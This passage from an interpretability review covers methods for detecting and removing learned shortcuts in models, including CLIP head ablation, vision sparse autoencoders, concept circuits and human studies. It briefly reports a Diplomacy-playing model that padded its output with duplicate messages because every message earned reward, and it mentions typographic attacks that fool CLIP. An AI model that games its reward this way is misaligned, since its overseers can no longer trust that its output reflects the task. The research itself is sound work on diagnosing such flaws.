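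In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with features for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found mathematics problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The dataset's creators had included this phrase in the formatting instructions they gave the model that wrote the answers. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

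Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tulu-3 itself had learned the pattern. By comparing examples with and without the phrase, they identified five properties of the prompts that might trigger it. They then generated new problems that varied in these properties, for example with one part or several, and with or without a character in the story. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a mathematics problem had several parts and a character. Some coding problems with both properties also triggered the phrase, and they did so more often than single-part coding problems without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model built on the same base, never used the phrase.

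Tulu-3 had learned something much like a shortcut, though it is not a classifier. A character and a list of sub-questions have no meaningful connection to whether an answer should end with a hope that it is correct. The researchers found the pattern without already suspecting it, which SHIFT's experiment could not show was possible. But they had developed the method themselves and no outsiders took part, so the case doesn't show how often other people would notice such a pattern or how many false leads they would follow.

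The comparison method was a language model that read the examples in batches of 1,000 and suggested up to ten correlations per batch. It missed the phrase "I hope it is correct", and many of its suggestions were obvious, such as that requests for a translation go with translations. But the phrase is a fixed string of words, so a program that counted repeated phrases might well have found it too. Comparing the features with such a program would have been a harder test.

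Yan and colleagues were similarly surprised by the Diplomacy player. One of their features pointed to duplicate messages, which made sense because the training rewarded each message. While looking into this, they noticed that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple search for text patterns confirmed both kinds of duplication.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their search on planted correlations by mixing ten artificial texts into 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts included Croatian with many emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang. The SAE method's list of candidates contained the planted pairs, while the language model found them only in some orderings of the texts. The researchers knew which pairs to look for, so this tests whether the list includes them, not whether a person would recognise them if they didn't already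 know them.

The result depended on the SAE's dictionary of features. With a smaller reader model and an SAE of about 65,000 features, the search recovered some of the planted correlations, but with much more noise. With about 16,000 features it recovered none, probably because the dictionary often lacked the relevant concepts. For example, none of its feature labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic", so even an attentive reader could not have found that pattern by name.

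## Internal features in image classifiers

To learn whether features help with photographs as well as text, one has to keep the images and change the method. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, and their approach inspired SHIFT.

The study used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors and gives a photograph a vector close to that of a fitting caption. CLIP can classify pictures without further training. To tell waterbirds from landbirds, it compares the picture's vector with those of two captions, such as "An image of a waterbird" and "An image of a landbird", and chooses the closer one. If the background misleads CLIP on this task, CLIP must have learned to rely on it from its original training data, since nobody trained it on the misleading bird photographs.

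### Attention heads that respond to places

CLIP's image network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, units that collect information from the patches. The network adds up what its parts produce, so the picture's final vector is a sum:

$$\mathbf{M}(I) = \sum_{l,h}\mathbf{c}^{\,l,h}(I) + \text{other terms}$$

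Here **c** is the contribution of head h in layer l to the vector of picture I. CLIP scores a caption by comparing its vector with the picture's, so each head also contributes separately to the score. Suppose a picture shows a landbird on water. One head responds to animals and adds 2 to the lead of "landbird" over "waterbird", while another responds to places and subtracts 3. The lead is −1, so CLIP classifies the picture as "waterbird". If the second head's average contribution over many pictures is 0, replacing its output with that average raises the lead to 2 and corrects the classification.

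To find out what a head responds to, Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,498 general descriptions of images. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then subtracts that direction from the output and searches again. The top descriptions for one head included "A semicircular arch" and "An oval", while those for another were places such as "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior". Some heads had no clear theme.

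The researchers read these lists, marked the heads that dealt with locations, and replaced each one's output with its average. They tested three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. As a control, they ablated ten random heads five times and kept the best result. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated |
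|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The gain of 25 points on ViT-L is large, but a random ablation gained 10 points by chance. The repair was also incomplete. Before the ablation, ViT-L recognised 94.8% of landbirds on land and 47.7% on water, a gap of 47 points, and afterwards the gap was still 22 points. On ViT-H, the ablation lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%.

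As in SHIFT's experiment, the researchers knew the shortcut when they chose what to ablate, and they describe the test as reducing *known* spurious cues. The test shows that people can use descriptions of a network's parts to weaken a shortcut in images without retraining or group labels.

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. Ablating the location heads again raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for all three model sizes, by 8 to 17 points, but it lowered accuracy on the harder CounterAnimal photographs by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a repair will help with ordinary photographs.

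Yeo and colleagues suggest that a person reading descriptions can't tell a head that represents the background from one that links the background to the bird. They located heads of the second kind by comparing mismatched pictures that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Ablating these heads did much less harm to CLIP's ability to name the background. Their full method also strengthens the information about the bird, which contributed more than the ablation. The full method reached 71% to 75% on the worst group of Waterbirds and slightly improved accuracy on CounterAnimal. But it needs group labels, or at least a named attribute for which CLIP can guess the labels, so it can't find an unknown shortcut.

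*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers. Ablating the ten components most associated with location, but not with birds, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for every model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, extend the approach to smaller parts by dividing each head into separate directions, using the same decomposition that GRASP applies to changes in weights. They describe each direction with a few short phrases, such as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter" for one direction. In principle, a person could then remove one direction and keep the rest of the head.

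### Sparse autoencoders on image patches

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split a vision transformer's activations into features, much as it does for a language model, with image patches in place of words. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the activation vectors of individual patches. A person interprets a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, with the responsible patches highlighted. The researchers test that interpretation by changing the feature's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

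Some features correspond to concepts that have no fixed appearance or position. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of Copacabana's pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. Features like these could help with cues whose position varies between images, which are difficult for SpRAy.

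Features are easy to mislabel. When Stevens and colleagues searched for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, the closest match responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who checked only Brazilian images would have accepted it as a Brazil feature.

Image patches also seem to activate more features than text tokens do. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features for a typical patch, compared with averages of 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2, an older language model. The numbers depend on how researchers train the SAE, but hundreds of features per patch are too many to read through without some ranking.

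They then tested how each feature affects CLIP's answers by turning it up to a high value and measuring how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature that shifts all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that divides it equally among n words scores about 1/n. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1. A similar share of neurons did too, but an SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. When they sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could promote about 550 of the words and the neurons only about 50.

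Joseph and colleagues also suppressed selected features and report better results on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs, where they suppressed blondness to improve gender classification. Suppressing features in the middle layers worked best. A third test used typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP answer "tiger". Suppressing features for written text defended against these attacks better than previous methods did. The written word is much like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but the researchers knew about all three cues beforehand.

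### How readable the features are

To measure how interpretable the features of vision SAEs are, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), adapted a test from language models in September 2026:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. Show a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a feature, with the activation in each cell, and ask what the feature responds to.
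3. Ask a language model to use that explanation to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random.
4. Score the feature by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

They tested 27 combinations of SAE design, image network and dataset. The SAEs reproduced about 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the explanations' average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a feature's activation. Shuffling the captions for one SAE lowered its average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the explanations contained real information.

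A low score could also come from the captions, because they leave out visual details and a fixed grid can cut an object into pieces. The scores therefore don't show that a person looking at the pictures would find the features equally hard to understand.

The team had 16 people try the same task on two features, for branches and water. Most people named the concepts correctly but had more trouble predicting where the features would be active. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 pictures, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A bird classifier might misuse background cues like branches and water, so it is encouraging that people could name them, but two features are little evidence about the thousands in a dictionary.

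Chiaburu and colleagues found that their score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of interpretability, including a separate measure of how similar the pictures that activate a feature are. An SAE can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Concept circuits that flag a shortcut

All these repairs began with a known cue. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) tried to automate the search for cues as well. Their method maps a circuit of features for a whole vision transformer and flags suspicious connections.

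Instead of an SAE, they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which learns to imitate the calculations of the network's MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Once trained, the CLT has fixed weights, so the researchers can calculate how strongly a feature s feeds a later feature t without running any pictures:

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l}\mathbf{d}_{s,l},\; \mathbf{e}_t \Big\rangle$$

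The vector **d** is what feature s writes to layer l, and **e** is the direction that activates feature t. The sum covers the layers between the two features. If the **d** vectors add up to (1, 2) and **e** is (3, 1), the weight is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

Some pairs of features have a large weight but are almost never active together. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the share of pictures in which both features are active. If the two features in the example are both active in 4% of pictures, the adjusted weight is 0.2. To check these weights, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while ablating random features did not lower it.

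To look for shortcuts in a class, they first find a feature that strongly supports the class label. They then compare the weight of every earlier feature that feeds it with how often the two are active together in pictures of the class. The pictures come from three collections, to reduce the influence of any one of them. The comparison gives three labels:

| | Often active with the class | Seldom active with the class |
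|---|---|---|
| **Large weight** | "Causal" | "Spurious" |
| **Small weight** | "Non-discriminative" | (no label) |

In the paper's two examples, from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged a graffiti feature for freight cars and a bird feeder feature for hummingbirds. An earlier large search for shortcuts in ImageNet had found the same two cues. This is good evidence that the rule can recover real shortcuts without prior knowledge of them, but the paper does not report how many of the flagged features were false alarms.

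The rule could miss the most consistent shortcuts. If every wolf in the pictures stands on snow, the snow feature is often active with the class and has a large weight, so it meets the rule's criteria for "causal". Adding pictures from other collections helps only if the wolves in them are not on snow. The rule is better suited to cues like graffiti, which may appear on a small share of freight cars but even less often in other pictures.

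It could also flag legitimate evidence. A feature for an unusual type of freight car would rarely be active on images of freight cars, but the network should still use it. Chen and colleagues describe the discovery as automatic but acknowledge that a person has to interpret the features. That person also has to decide whether graffiti is part of what makes something a freight car.

The researchers tested removal only on Waterbirds, where the shortcut was already known. They did not report ablating the graffiti or bird-feeder feature to see whether the classifier improved. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, drew one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from training pictures with land backgrounds, and ablated every feature found in only one circuit. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

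| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 98 | 48 |
| Random features | 100 | 22 |
| SAE | 99 | 53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97 | 56 |
| SpLiCE, with land concepts removed by hand | 97 | 60 |
| Concept circuit | 95 | 71 |

The concept circuit did best on waterbirds over land, but both groups in the table have land backgrounds. An ablation that made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise the score for waterbirds on land and slightly lower the score for landbirds on land. Random ablation seems to have caused the opposite shift, toward "landbird". Results for landbirds on water would show whether the background matters less, but the paper doesn't report them.

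This method of choosing features can also select useful ones for removal. Most of the training pictures with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit and be ablated along with the features for waves. Concept activation vectors have the same problem when the two sets of examples used to compute them come from different classes.

### VisionLogic and the huskies

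None of these researchers asked people to find a shortcut. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested concept explanations with people, using the same prediction task in which relevance maps had helped on huskies and wolves.

VisionLogic uses the neurons that feed a network's last layer rather than SAE features. It ranks them by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them one at a time until the selected neurons alone give the network's prediction. Suppose a snow neuron adds 3 to "wolf" and nothing to "husky", while an ear neuron adds 1 to "wolf" and 3.5 to "husky". The network predicts "wolf", by 4 to 3.5. VisionLogic stops after the snow neuron, because "wolf" already leads by 3 to 0. The explanation is short, but it omits the ear neuron's strong evidence for "husky". In real networks, the median number of selected neurons ranged from one to seven.

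The method then looks for the part of the picture that activates each neuron. A program uses an attribution map to choose a region and blurs it. If the neuron's activation drops below a threshold, the program accepts the region. Otherwise, it tries a larger one. This check is an advantage over an ordinary relevance map, but blurring can produce a picture unlike any the network has processed.

The researchers recruited 531 people online and kept the answers of the 465 who passed their checks. Each participant saw explanations from VisionLogic or one of two earlier concept methods (ACE and CRAFT), control maps that don't depend on the model, or no explanations. The table gives the utility scores, which are 1 for people without explanations.

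| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

On huskies and wolves, people with VisionLogic correctly predicted 85% of the answers on average, compared with 68% for people without explanations. VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative on this task. On otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but the paper reports no significant advantage over having no explanation. None of the methods helped with the foxes, and relevance maps had not helped with them either.

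This is good evidence that an explanation based on internal features can help people recognise a background shortcut in photographs. It doesn't show that features work better than maps, because no group saw an attribution map of the classifier. Grad-CAM's utility of 1.34 in the earlier study by Colin and colleagues can't show which method is better either, because that study used different participants and materials. ACE and CRAFT also explain a model through concepts, but neither clearly helped.

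As in the earlier study, participants did not have to decide whether the model's rule was a bad one.

### A repeated background that few people minded

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, instead had 59 participants rate a simulated AI that classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. To explain each decision, the screen showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI seemed to be using the background if all five pictures had the same one as the original, and ignoring it if the backgrounds varied.

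The researchers varied the background and three relevant features independently, over 128 trials per person. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

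Participants correctly gave higher ratings when the pictures agreed on a relevant feature. A careful inspector would also prefer varied backgrounds, but participants gave slightly higher ratings when the background stayed the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty participants rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred variation. When the pictures disagreed about the person's distance from the tracks, participants also gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

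An instruction video had warned the participants that explanations could be too similar to the original picture, and that this might mean the AI would fail on other images. In the blinded study of dog classifiers, by contrast, people who had been warned and saw named TCAV scores did reject the faulty model. Those scores included a bar labelled with the name of the shortcut, which is more explicit than five pictures with the same background.

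Participants could have noticed the background and still thought the AI had done its job, especially if its decision was right, so the ratings don't prove that they overlooked it. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question, whether the background matters to danger, and ignored it because it doesn't. SHIFT's judges answer that easier question directly, but they ablate irrelevant features instead of ignoring them. The participants were also novices, and the decisions and explanations they saw didn't come from a real model.

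People usually see a vision SAE feature in a similar form, as a set of pictures that activate it. If the pictures contain a bird, a branch and some water, the viewer has to work out which of these the feature responds to, and then object if it is irrelevant. Nobody in these studies asked blinded participants to judge from such features whether a classifier was fit to use. The image experiments show that people can reduce a network's reliance on a known background cue by changing its internal parts, and that one kind of concept explanation helped people recognise snow. No one has yet tested whether features reveal unsuspected shortcuts in photographs more often than relevance maps do.
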